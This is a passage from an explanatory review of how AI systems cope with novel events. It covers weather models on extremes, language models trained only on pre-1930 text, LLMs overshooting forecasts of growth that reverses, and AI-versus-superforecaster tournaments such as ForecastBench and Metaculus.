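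These results are consistent with the FourCastNet experiment, because a model trained on the whole world may have seen weather elsewhere that resembles a local record. A heatwave that is unprecedented in London may resemble past ones in Madrid. The review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) describes a study of the extreme rain in Dubai in 2024. The rain was about twice the heaviest in the training data for that region, yet two AI models predicted it up to eight days ahead. The researchers attributed the models' success to similar storms elsewhere in the data, which is much like how FourCastNet succeeded across oceans.

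AI models have also done very well on real hurricanes. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reported in September that DeepMind's model was the most accurate publicly available guide to storm paths that season. It beat the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts on paths and roughly matched them on strength. When Hurricane Isaias approached in October, conventional models at first predicted landfall in southeastern Louisiana, but DeepMind's model correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports a benefit of up to an extra day of warning.

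However, a good forecast of a storm's path is weak evidence of extrapolation. The path depends mostly on large-scale winds that are not rare, and FourCastNet predicted the paths of Category 5 storms even without having trained on strong ones. Predicting a storm's strength is a harder test. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that a DeepMind model predicted locations better than the physics-based model for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. It still underestimated peak winds, which the physics-based model predicted more accurately. Since DeepMind's model had strong storms in its training data, we can't tell from its successes how it would have done without them.

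### Language models that stop at 1930

A vintage language model is trained only on text written before a chosen year. Felin and Holweg imagined one trained on everything written up to 1633, and researchers have now built models with later cutoffs. They can use events after the cutoff to test how a model deals with what came next.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model with 13 billion adjustable values. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. To see how it handled later events, they took nearly 5,000 short descriptions from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and measured how improbable each one was according to the model:

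bits per byte = −log₂ P(text) ÷ number of bytes in the text.

P(text) is the probability the model gives to the whole description, and a byte stores roughly one English letter. Dividing by length makes short and long descriptions comparable. At 1 bit per byte, a 100-letter description has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. At 1.2 bits per byte, its probability is 1 in 2¹²⁰, about a million times smaller.

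The average surprise increased after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This may be because descriptions of later events are harder for any model to predict. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, checked this by comparing a modern model from Meta with vintage models on 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines. The vintage models included their own TypewriterLM, which uses text from 1700 to 1913. Surprise started to rise around each vintage model's cutoff, while the modern model's surprise stayed flat and fell slightly for recent events.

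The rise shows that the vintage models lack information about later events, but it is little evidence of how well they could have predicted those events. A sentence about a satellite launch would surprise a 1930 model because of its vocabulary alone, and it would surprise a person from 1930 too.

*Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) shows how closely a model's surprise at events depends on the documents available for training. Liu trained a model on classical Chinese books selected as written before 1840, then tested it on histories compiled later. Relative to a modern model's, its surprise was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. But the increase began in the 1820s, before the intended cutoff, because most of the court chronicles in the training data ended in 1820. In a pair of smaller models, adding later court records to the training data reduced the increase from 33% to 16%.

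### What the vintage models can do

Levine and colleagues also built a "modern twin" of talkie, with the same design and amount of computing but trained on text from today's web. The twin did better on standard tests, but the gap shrank by about half when the researchers removed questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930. The two models did similarly well on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

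Old-fashioned wording can put modern models at a disadvantage in the same way. Luo and colleagues selected questions about activities such as cooking and fishing from a test of common sense. They then had a modern language model rewrite some of them as if the date were before 1800, so that baking cookies became baking biscuits at the hearth. After the rewrite, accuracy fell from 66% to 54% for Qwen3-4B, a modern model, and rose from 36% to 40% for TypewriterLM. Qwen3-4B's lead shrank from 30 percentage points to 14, so much of it had depended on familiar language.

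Computer programming is a more demanding test for a model with no text from the age of digital computers. Levine and colleagues gave vintage and modern models a few short Python programs as examples, then asked them to write new ones. They measured the share of problems that each model solved at least once in 100 attempts. The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, though larger vintage models solved more than smaller ones.

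All their correct answers were either simple one-line programs or small changes to an example. In the most impressive case, talkie received a program that encodes messages with a shift cipher and had to write the decoder. It copied the program and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues suggest that this shows some understanding of inverse operations. The result is encouraging, but a model could also find a one-character change by chance in 100 attempts.

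Michael Hla set a harder problem for GPT-1900, a model trained on text from before 1900, with 3.3 billion adjustable values. He gave it observations from the experiments that led physicists to quantum theory and relativity, to see whether it would arrive at the same ideas. Some of its answers came close, including a statement that light consists of definite quantities of energy. Hla concluded that the model was too small to reason in any meaningful way, though it showed glimpses of intuition.

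Even those glimpses may partly reflect later knowledge. Hla chose the observations knowing which ones had turned out to matter, whereas physicists in 1900 had to pick them out from many other puzzles. Luo and colleagues also point out that GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from answers that modern language models had written freely. The proposed "Einstein test" is meant to show whether a model could make a major discovery without such help.

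### Leaks, bad scans and small models

Keeping later knowledge out of a vintage model is difficult. When Levine and colleagues asked an earlier version of talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it correctly named Franklin Roosevelt and listed some of his laws. The larger version also had some details about the Second World War and the division of Germany. Such facts can get in through misdated documents or modern introductions and footnotes in old books.

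TypewriterLM had a similar problem. Luo and colleagues traced its mentions of the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to journals that a library had dated by the year each series began. Liu's first attempt failed worse. A program that searched for dynasty names mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, for the sixth-century Liang dynasty. When the resulting model was given a list of emperors' reigns up to 1840 and asked to continue it, it named the next emperor.

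Luo and colleagues tried to measure such leaks by asking the models about events before and after their cutoffs. The conversational version of talkie gave correct details and the right year for 34.5% of earlier events and almost none of the later ones. The best version of TypewriterLM did so for 6.2% of earlier events and 0.1% of later ones. This test may miss some leakage, because a model that can recall only 6% of the events before its cutoff could also contain later facts that the questions do not bring out.

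Training a vintage model to hold a conversation can introduce modern habits too. Levine and colleagues used one of Anthropic's Claude models to judge talkie's answers, and an early version of talkie began replying in the style of internet lists. Luo and colleagues avoided some of this by taking their example answers from old documents and using only words from the source passage and a few common function words.

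Poor scans are another obstacle, since every old page must be converted into digital text. In Levine and colleagues' tests, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

Finally, vintage models are small. Talkie was trained on about a fiftieth of the text that Felin and Holweg cite for a large model of early 2024. Huang and colleagues found that small networks tend to miss rare skills, so talkie might fail at a task that a larger model with the same cutoff could do. Comparing talkie with its modern twin helps control for this because both have the same size and computing, although the twin learned from cleaner text.

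### No one from the period to compare with

Researchers can't give these tests to a matching group of people, because the adults of 1913 and 1930 have died and nobody alive today can have a century of knowledge removed. Some people's predictions from the time survive, but they are often the ones that turned out to be famously right or wrong.

In a well-known 1894 speech, the American physicist Albert Michelson said it seemed probable that most of the great underlying principles of physics were firmly established, and that further progress would come mainly from applying them carefully. By the end of 1905, physicists had discovered X-rays, radioactivity and the electron, and Max Planck and Albert Einstein had laid the foundations of quantum theory and relativity. An experiment that Michelson carried out with Edward Morley in 1887 became standard evidence for relativity.

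Michelson had some of the crucial evidence and still expected the future of physics to look like its recent past, much as FourCastNet predicted storms within the range of its data. But he said in the same speech that it was never safe to rule out new marvels, so he was less certain than people often suggest. Others who had learned the same physics found the new principles with the help of experiments that nobody had done in 1894. The example shows that an expert can make this kind of mistake, but not how often people make it or whether a model with the same information would do better.

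### A rule that survives when its usual signs reverse

Removing data can show where a model fails, while changing the variety of the data can show what helps it succeed. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, a paper from November, trained small networks to complete patterns of words. For example, after "cat lamp cat, spoon river", the next word should be "spoon", because the first group repeats its first word. After "cat lamp lamp, spoon river", it should be "river". (The real experiment used arbitrary symbols instead of English words.)

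In some versions of the training data, every word had a fixed role. "Cat" and "spoon" might appear only as the first word of a group, and "lamp" and "river" only as the second. A network could then succeed without comparing words, by learning to repeat the first word of the new pair whenever the example ended in "cat" and the second whenever it ended in "lamp".

Li and Webb then swapped the roles. After "lamp cat lamp, river spoon", the rule still gives "river", but a network that relies on the old association will answer "spoon". The networks in this test had never been trained on a case where the association and the rule disagreed.

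The result depended on how many different words the training data contained. With 100 words in fixed roles, networks did well on ordinary problems but failed when the roles were reversed. With a much larger vocabulary, they followed the rule even when every word had kept a fixed role in training, probably because learning one rule is easier than memorising the roles of thousands of words.

To check how the networks reached their answers, Li and Webb altered the part of a network's internal state that represented a word's role. A network that was using the rule should then give the answer that the other pattern required. In tests without fixed roles, the alteration almost never worked on networks trained with 50 words and nearly always worked on those trained with 500 or more. With 100 words, it worked 5% of the time if the training data contained two rules and 95% if it contained ten.

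The network's design mattered much less. When the vocabulary was large, even a simple network without attention, which Transformers use to relate words to one another, learned the rule and passed the reversed test. In *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, by contrast, whether networks could handle strings longer than those in training depended on their design. Variety in training may therefore be enough for only some kinds of novelty.

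Li and Webb's experiment shows that a network can learn from data in which a misleading association always holds and still answer correctly when that association reverses. Their networks were tiny by current standards, and the task was artificial. The rule stayed the same, so the experiment does not show that varied data would help when the rule changes. More training also helped networks with small vocabularies, which at first solved the ordinary problems by a statistical shortcut and much later began to use the rule. By contrast, more practice on the water jars made Crooks and McNeil's students less likely to find a new method.

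## Forecasts of growth that suddenly reverses

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found that more capable language models gave worse long-range forecasts when a quantity grew faster and faster and then reversed, according to a score that counts how far off a forecast is. This is an exception to what we might expect from Huang and colleagues, who found that larger networks learn rare tasks that smaller ones miss, which suggests that more capable models would cope better with unusual events.

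They tested 29 models, from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and ranked them by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many standard tests. They then compared this ranking with the models' ranking as forecasters. A rank correlation of +1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

### Scoring a whole forecast

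For each quantity, a model gave the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles. A 90th percentile of 3,000 cases means a 90% chance of 3,000 cases or fewer.

Suppose two forecasters both give a 90% chance of more than 500 cases, but one puts the 90th percentile at 3,000 cases and the other at 10,000. If there turn out to be 1,000 cases, both get a Brier score of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 on the 500-case question, so the score doesn't reflect the difference between their forecasts.

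Pinball loss can, because it depends on the distance between a percentile and the outcome. If y is the outcome and q is the forecaster's percentile at level τ (0.9 for the 90th), then

loss = τ × (y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q.

If the outcome is 1,000, a forecaster whose 90th percentile was 3,000 loses 0.1 × 2,000 = 200, and one whose 90th percentile was 10,000 loses 0.1 × 9,000 = 900. If the outcome had been 12,000, the first would have lost 8,100 and the second only 1,800. The penalty for a 90th percentile below the outcome is nine times the penalty for one above it by the same amount, so forecasters do best by naming a figure that they expect the outcome to exceed one time in ten.

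The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) combines the losses at every percentile. An equivalent formula is

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz.

F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome y is z or less, and 1[y ≤ z] is 1 if y is z or less and 0 otherwise. The squared difference is the Brier score for the question "Will there be more than z cases?", and the CRPS adds up these scores for every possible z. For example, the two forecasters might give 5% and 25% chances of more than 5,000 cases. Since the outcome was 1,000, their Brier scores for that question are 0.0025 and 0.0625. The second forecaster continues to be penalized for values of z up to 10,000 and beyond.

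### Simulated games and epidemics

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes a forecasting test based on Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, discover technologies and fight wars. Computer players play the first 60 turns. A language model then reads a report of about 300 lines on the game so far and answers questions such as how many cities a civilisation will have at turn 240. The answers come from the rest of the game. Each game is new, so no model can have seen the outcome in training. Nine models also answered questions about facts stated in the reports and got almost all of them right, so misreading doesn't explain their poor forecasts.

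Merrill and colleagues asked about six quantities in these games. More capable models tended to make better forecasts 30 turns ahead (a correlation of +0.67) but worse ones 210 turns ahead (−0.42). At 210 turns, the correlation was negative for the treasury, territory, population and number of cities, all of which can collapse. It was positive for the number of technologies, which can never fall, and for the game's overall score, which is protected from long declines.

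Treasuries strongly influenced this result. In 91% of the games, a treasury fell by more than 40% from its peak, and about half of the late outcomes were below the models' 10th percentile, although only one in ten should have been. When the researchers left treasuries out, the correlation at 210 turns shrank to −0.26, which could be due to chance.

Because so much happens in a game, the researchers also simulated 50 epidemics with a standard model. It divides a population of N people into those who can still catch the disease (S), those who have it (I) and those who have recovered. Each day,

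new infections = β × S × I ÷ N,

where β is the number of people that one infected person would infect per day if everybody could still catch the disease. At first S is almost equal to N, so the epidemic grows exponentially. If β is 0.4 and 15% of infected people recover each day, the number of infected people grows by 25% a day. Some time between days 70 and 149, a public-health measure cuts β by 30–70%. In this example, a 70% cut would make the number of infected people fall by at least 3% a day.

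The models received the first 60 days as a list of numbers, with no indication that the numbers described a disease, and forecast up to 210 days further. Growth of 25% a day for 210 days would multiply the number by about 2 × 10²⁰, but none of the simulated populations had more than a million people. More capable models did worse on these epidemics (−0.62).

For comparison, the researchers made series that rose in a straight line and then dropped in the same way. More capable models did better on these (+0.61), and also when the drop was permanent. A sudden drop was therefore not enough to cause the problem, which appeared only when growth had been accelerating. (One of the paper's appendices describes the straight-line result as no correlation instead of a positive one, but in neither version do capable models do worse.)

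### Real outbreaks and prices

Merrill and colleagues then repeated the test with real data, again without labels. The table gives the correlations between capability and accuracy, measured by the CRPS.

| Series | How far ahead | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game worlds | 210 turns | −0.42 | −0.72 to −0.02 |
| Simulated epidemics | up to 210 days | −0.62 | −0.83 to −0.26 |
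| Straight-line growth, then a drop | up to 210 days | +0.61 | +0.30 to +0.82 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | 30–210 days | −0.54 | −0.78 to −0.19 |
| House prices in 19 US metropolitan areas from 2006 | 36 months | −0.67 | −0.82 to −0.40 |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | 12–48 months | −0.59 | −0.82 to −0.25 |
| Measles cases, 1,339 series | 2 weeks | +0.64 | +0.33 to +0.85 |
| Measles cases, 1,339 series | 16 weeks | −0.42 | −0.70 to −0.03 |
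| Measles cases, 1,339 series | 20 weeks | −0.41 | −0.69 to −0.03 |

The intervals show how much each correlation might change with a different selection of models. They don't allow for a different selection of series, which matters most for the hyperinflations because there are only 12.

The researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because they already knew that the growth had broken. A forecaster who always predicted an end to growth would do well on such data, so these results can't show how often models make this mistake in practice. The measles data are a better test because they include both severe and mild outbreaks, covering every season from 1928 to 1962, before the vaccine, in every US state or territory with good enough records. Even so, each series starts while cases are rising, and measles seasons always end. Merrill and colleagues did not test series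 in which accelerating growth continued, where a bold forecast would have been accurate.

Influenza did not show the same reversal. The correlation was +0.14 for 50 recent US series and +0.22 for explosive epidemics between 1919 and 1951, and either could easily be due to chance. Merrill and colleagues think influenza doesn't grow steeply enough to mislead the models. That fits their explanation, but the test on the older epidemics included only seven models, too few to rule out a negative correlation.

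### A few enormous misses

Merrill and colleagues' explanation is that more capable models detect accelerating growth better and raise the top of their forecasts to follow it, while the bottom stays where it was. The pinball losses support this. For measles, the correlation at the 90th percentile fell from +0.63 at two weeks ahead to −0.44 at 16 weeks, while the correlation at the 10th percentile changed much less.

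But the models usually forecast too few cases of measles. At 16 weeks, an average of only 21% of outcomes were below the models' 90th percentile, when about 90% should have been. More capable models tended to come closer to the right percentage (a correlation of +0.54), so their poor scores must come from a minority of forecasts that were far too high. Three models had an average CRPS above 100,000 cases, while three of the best, all from Mistral, averaged about 400.

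One very large miss can give a forecaster who is usually more accurate a worse average error. Suppose one forecaster misses by 500 cases ten times in a row, while another misses by 100 cases nine times and by 10,000 once. The second is closer nine times out of ten but has an average error of 1,090 cases, more than twice the first forecaster's.

The choice of score therefore affects whether more capable models look better or worse. When Merrill and colleagues turned the game forecasts into yes-or-no predictions, the correlation between capability and performance was +0.50 by the Brier score, compared with −0.51 by the CRPS for the original forecasts. For measles at 16 weeks, they tried nine thresholds spread across the range of actual outcomes, and more capable models had better Brier scores at all nine. Since the CRPS adds up Brier scores over every threshold, these models' worse CRPS results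 probably came mostly from thresholds higher than almost any actual outcome.

There are many such thresholds when the score counts individual cases, and the range from 10,000 to 100,000 contains a hundred times as many as the range from 100 to 1,000. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, recommend also scoring the logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes, so that a forecast ten times too high gets the same penalty as one ten times too low. If the outcome is 1,000, forecasts of 100 and 10,000 miss by 900 and 9,000 cases, but their logarithms miss by the same amount. When they rescored real COVID-19 forecasts this way, the ranking of the models changed, and failing to predict a downturn after a peak was penalized less. *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a later test using the same game, scores treasuries and populations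 by their logarithms.

Merrill and colleagues reply that the size of the overshoot is the failure they want to measure. That is reasonable if someone will use the forecast to buy hospital beds, because the cost depends on how many they buy. But the measles result shows that capable models had a larger total error, which doesn't mean they were wrong more often.

A low average error can also hide a failure. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, tested models built to forecast numerical series on traffic speeds. The average error was about 3 miles per hour overall but reached 11 when traffic was switching between free-flowing and congested. During these switches, ranges that should have contained the true speed 90% of the time did so as little as 55%. The overall average error was low because most of the data came from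 free-flowing traffic.

### Size and post-training

More capable models differ from less capable ones in age, size and training, among other things. To separate the effects of size and training, Merrill and colleagues compared four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. Two had 70 billion adjustable values and two had 405 billion. One model of each size had learned only to continue text, and the other had also been post-trained to act as an assistant. Each model continued 100 simulated epidemics and 100 straight-line series that never dropped. The table shows the median CRPS 210 days ahead, where lower is better.

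| Model size | Epidemics, text training only | Epidemics, with post-training | Straight lines, text training only | Straight lines, with post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 190 | 230 | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| 405 billion | 680 | 23,000 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Larger model size and post-training each made forecasts of the epidemics worse, and together they made them far worse than either did alone. Post-training increased the error at least tenfold on 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. The larger model's median error also rose steeply, so a few extreme forecasts cannot explain the result.

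Post-training combines several steps, and the experiment can't show which one made the forecasts worse. The models continued the list of numbers instead of naming percentiles, because models without post-training don't follow instructions reliably. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and other model families might behave differently.

In the main tests on epidemics and prices, the researchers set the models' step-by-step reasoning to its lowest level. The available evidence suggests that more reasoning would not have helped much. In the game worlds, where 11 models reasoned normally, the correlation among those models was −0.56. When the researchers gave three leading models more time to reason about 300 measles series, some forecasts 8 and 12 weeks ahead improved, but those 16 and 20 weeks ahead hardly changed.

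### Knowing that growth can stop

A person who knows that rising numbers are case counts can expect the epidemic to end, even without knowing when. A forecaster given only unlabelled numbers doesn't know this, so Merrill and colleagues told the models what the numbers were.

For COVID-19, the labels gave the country and the starting date. With them, the correlation between model capability and forecast accuracy went from −0.49 to +0.39, so the more capable models forecast better. This comparison used slightly fewer models than the one in the table. Labels also helped with house prices, measles and the simulated epidemics, but made no difference for hyperinflation. A general warning that the trend "may or may not continue" did not help with COVID-19 and helped little with hyperinflation.

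The models recognised the hyperinflations. When the researchers asked four of them what was happening to the economy in each country and period, 46 of the 48 answers correctly described the crisis. In one forecast of Brazilian prices, based on data from 1985–1989, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that hyperinflation "could also stabilize (currency reform)", then continued "But following the trend..." and gave a median about seven million times too high. Small errors in a growth rate can compound into an error that large. Overestimating the monthly growth factor by 39% for four years would produce one of about that size.

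Merrill and colleagues leave open why a label helped with COVID-19 waves but not with hyperinflation. One possibility is contamination, because a model that can identify the country and date of a COVID-19 wave may reproduce the actual case numbers from its training data. Newspapers and websites published those numbers every day. Another possibility is that COVID-19 waves are known for rising and falling within months, while "hyperinflation" suggests that prices will keep soaring. A model that correctly identifies a hyperinflation can still get its end date wrong, and the researchers did not ask for that date. After a successful reform, prices usually stay high but rise more slowly, so a forecaster needs to know roughly when the reform will come.

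People can also know about a mistake and still make it. In an experiment in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, participants underestimated how many cases exponential growth would produce, even though 83% of one group and 91% of another had expected other people to do so.

Two studies told models about a specific change, rather than only that some change was possible. Lee and colleagues altered saved games, for example by adding 500 gold to a treasury, and told nine models about the changes. Each model's forecasts for the altered games improved on average. Li and colleagues ran a stricter test that included "placebo" alterations, which should have had little effect. The models, which were newer and had their reasoning switched on, changed their forecasts about as much for the placebos as for real alterations. In the main setting, nine of the eleven models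 would have come closer to the true size of the effects by predicting no effect.

### People facing the same turn

Unlike the overshooting models, people usually underestimate fast growth when they project it forward, a tendency called exponential growth bias. In a March 2020 survey by Lammers and colleagues, people underestimated the growth in coronavirus cases over the previous five days by about 46%.

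Both mistakes come from continuing an expected pattern. People tend to add similar amounts each time, while a model that has picked up the growth rate keeps multiplying by it. When growth stops, people's forecasts may be closer, but only because they were too low before. Weaker language models may also have scored well because they failed to detect the acceleration, without being any better at predicting when it would end.

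Merrill and colleagues tested no people, so they can't show how people would have done on their series. Lee and colleagues ran a trial in which ten people answered 24 questions about two game worlds. The group's average forecast scored 0.154, about the same as the 0.152 for spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. The participants came from the general public and found the task demanding, so we can infer little from their score about what a skilled forecaster could do.

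Forecasts made during a real epidemic allow a better comparison, though of people with mathematical models instead of language models. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, collected weekly forecasts from 32 volunteers, about half of them self-described experts, between October 2020 and March 2021. The volunteers' combined forecasts of cases two weeks ahead had 11% less error than a combination of other teams' models. A model that assumed each infected person would keep infecting the same number of others had 40% more error than the other teams' combined models.

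In October, the volunteers' forecasts for Germany were too low. When cases peaked in November, their forecasts were too high, though the model that assumed constant spread overshot by much more. The volunteers adjusted fastest, perhaps because they had heard about the partial lockdown that Germany announced on 2 November and the stricter testing rules that followed. The mathematical model used only the case numbers, much as the language models were given only unlabelled lists.

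The volunteers were also overconfident. They gave ranges that they expected to contain the actual number of cases 90% of the time, but the ranges did so in only 55% of forecasts two weeks ahead and 38% of forecasts four weeks ahead.

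## Forecasting tournaments between people and AI

The volunteers who forecast COVID-19 cases had heard about the lockdown, but the mathematical models used only case numbers. Forecasting tournaments reduce that difference by letting people and AI systems read the news and answer the same questions about the future. Each question has a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer. In early 2026, for example, one question was whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March.

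Live tournaments avoid contamination because nobody can have memorised the answers to their questions. The alternative is to test a model on events that happened after its training data ended. In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) point out that people can often only estimate when the data ended, and that later stages of training may add newer information. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues describe running into this problem at the forecasting company FutureSearch. They saved about 15 million documents so that models could "forecast" the last months of 2025 without seeing anything later. They could not use Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026, because it showed signs of knowing the outcomes.

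### Starting from a base rate

Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his collaborators first gave the name to the top 2% of forecasters in a US government tournament.

One of them, Dan Mayland, explains his method in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He was forecasting what share of US ride-hailing trips driverless cars would provide. He started from a base rate of 0.27% at the end of 2024. The evidence he found suggested that the share was doubling every year, so he forecast 0.27 × 2³ = 2.2% for 2027 and 0.27 × 2⁶ = 17.3% for 2030.

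He also did a "pre-mortem", imagining that the forecast had failed and asking why. A bad accident might lead to stricter rules and pause the growth. A single year without growth would halve his figure for 2030.

Mayland was extending an exponential curve for six years, much as the overshooting language models did with unlabelled numbers. But he knew what the numbers described, so he could think about what might stop them from growing.

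### ForecastBench

Karger and colleagues built ForecastBench to compare AI systems with people on questions about real events. A program writes half of the questions by filling in templates with regularly updated statistics from datasets. One example is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a certain date. A forecaster can look up how often the number has risen that much before, so base rates help a lot.

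The other half are "market questions", taken from prediction markets and forecasting websites. These more often concern one-off events with no obvious group of past cases to compare them with.

In 2024, superforecasters beat the best language model (p < 0.001). The leading models did only about as well as the median forecast in a survey of the general public.

By July 2026 the gap had almost closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. On market questions it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no named system had done before.

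The institute tested whether each system's overall accuracy differed from the superforecasters'. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large, in the same direction, if the two were equally accurate. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. All four are above the usual threshold of 0.05, but high values don't prove that two forecasters are equally good, because a test with too few questions also produces them. The institute therefore describes parity as "likely".

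### An old human score and a borrowed price

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the finding in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the human forecasts date from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone. They normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives. The AI systems have also answered later questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. It accepts that this comparison becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but had published no results from it by early December.

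Another objection is that AI systems may be borrowing their forecasts from people. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as the crowd's estimate of how likely the event is. ForecastBench shows forecasters this price. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates the score a forecaster would get by copying the market price, which represents the crowd's estimate. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 points, the copier would score about 71. ForecastBench's test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. The models therefore had almost no useful information about the events beyond the crowd's estimate, and their own reasoning made that estimate slightly worse.

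More elaborate systems did better, but few of them improved on the market. Dominus compared 527 forecasters with the market price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price the forecasters had seen, and 442 did significantly worse. Even when the benchmark was the older price, about three quarters of the entries on the public leaderboard did no better than copying it.

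The superforecasters had also seen the price, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". They and Cassi's system came closest to clearly beating the market. The superforecasters' average Brier score on 57 market questions was 0.083, better than the market's 0.100. Neither lead is convincing after allowing for the number of forecasters tested, although Dominus argues for looking at these two separately because others had singled them out beforehand.

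On market questions, the superforecasters and the best system each started from a crowd's estimate and may have improved it a little. The objection about prices therefore doesn't favour people over AI, but it does mean we can't tell from their parity how either would have handled the same events without that estimate.

A more recent result suggests that superforecasters can still improve on a market's forecasts. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts made the day before the election for 16 US Senate races. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.086, better than the market's 0.101. One race was still undecided, but its result could not change which score was better. The superforecasters had been more confident than the market that several Democrats would win, and Democrats did well in the election, so one correct judgement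 about the national mood could explain much of their lead. The comparison also did not include any AI forecasts.

### Professionals against bots

The forecasting website Metaculus recruits ten professional forecasters for each contest, so it doesn't have to compare AI systems with an old human score. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes its spring 2026 contest, in which the professionals and the AI systems, or "bots", answered 99 of the same questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it among themselves. The bots had to answer in the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combined the ten bots that did best on other questions into a team.

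For a yes-or-no question that turns out yes, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability).

A score of 0 means both teams gave the same probability, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The last column of the table translates each average into an example in which the professionals gave the correct answer a 50% chance.

| Contest | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability if professionals said 50% |
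|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December 2026, gives the professionals' lead as 0.26 points a question (p = 0.935), which is no real evidence that they were better. They had been significantly ahead in three of the four contests up to mid-2025. In its reply to the ForecastBench result, Good Judgment cited the professionals' large lead on Metaculus, which has since disappeared.

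Four individual professionals still beat every bot in the summer contest, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the bot team made it perform worse, and all 274 together scored −12.08.

People and bots also compete directly in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He withdrew that view in August 2026, when a bot was leading the summer cup and bots held five of the top ten places (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

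These contests reveal more about how forecasters handle novelty when something new happens in them more often. In the spring contest, the answer to 67% of the yes-or-no questions was no. Metaculus told its own bots to remember that "the world changes slowly most of the time" and to give extra weight to the status quo. This is good advice for winning a tournament, but a forecaster who follows it will miss some of the changes that do happen.

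The scoring can also hide very large errors. Metaculus rejects numerical forecasts that put almost no probability within the range it allows, so bots avoid the penalty for their worst misses. ForecastBench has used only yes-or-no questions, so its scores don't show how far a forecast overshot, as with the epidemics. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add questions about percentiles in autumn 2026.

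Professionals sometimes rely on the past when bots do not. On a Metaculus question about whether Elon Musk would attend the 2025 Super Bowl, the professionals gave a 78% chance, partly because he had gone in the previous two years, and the bots gave 20%. He did not attend. On another question, the professionals expected youth unemployment in China to fall after a jump in July, as it usually did at that time of year. The bots correctly predicted that it might stay high. Metaculus picked these questions as examples of bots doing better, so they don't show how often this happens.

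### When to leave the base rate

Liptay and colleagues studied what makes some AI forecasters better than others. They tested systems built on four leading models on up to 1,417 questions from October 2025. They also built a stronger system with techniques such as averaging several attempts and supplying forecasts on related questions. On the questions that all the systems completed, it had a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.119, compared with 0.130 for the best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, and 0.125 for an average of four forecasts.

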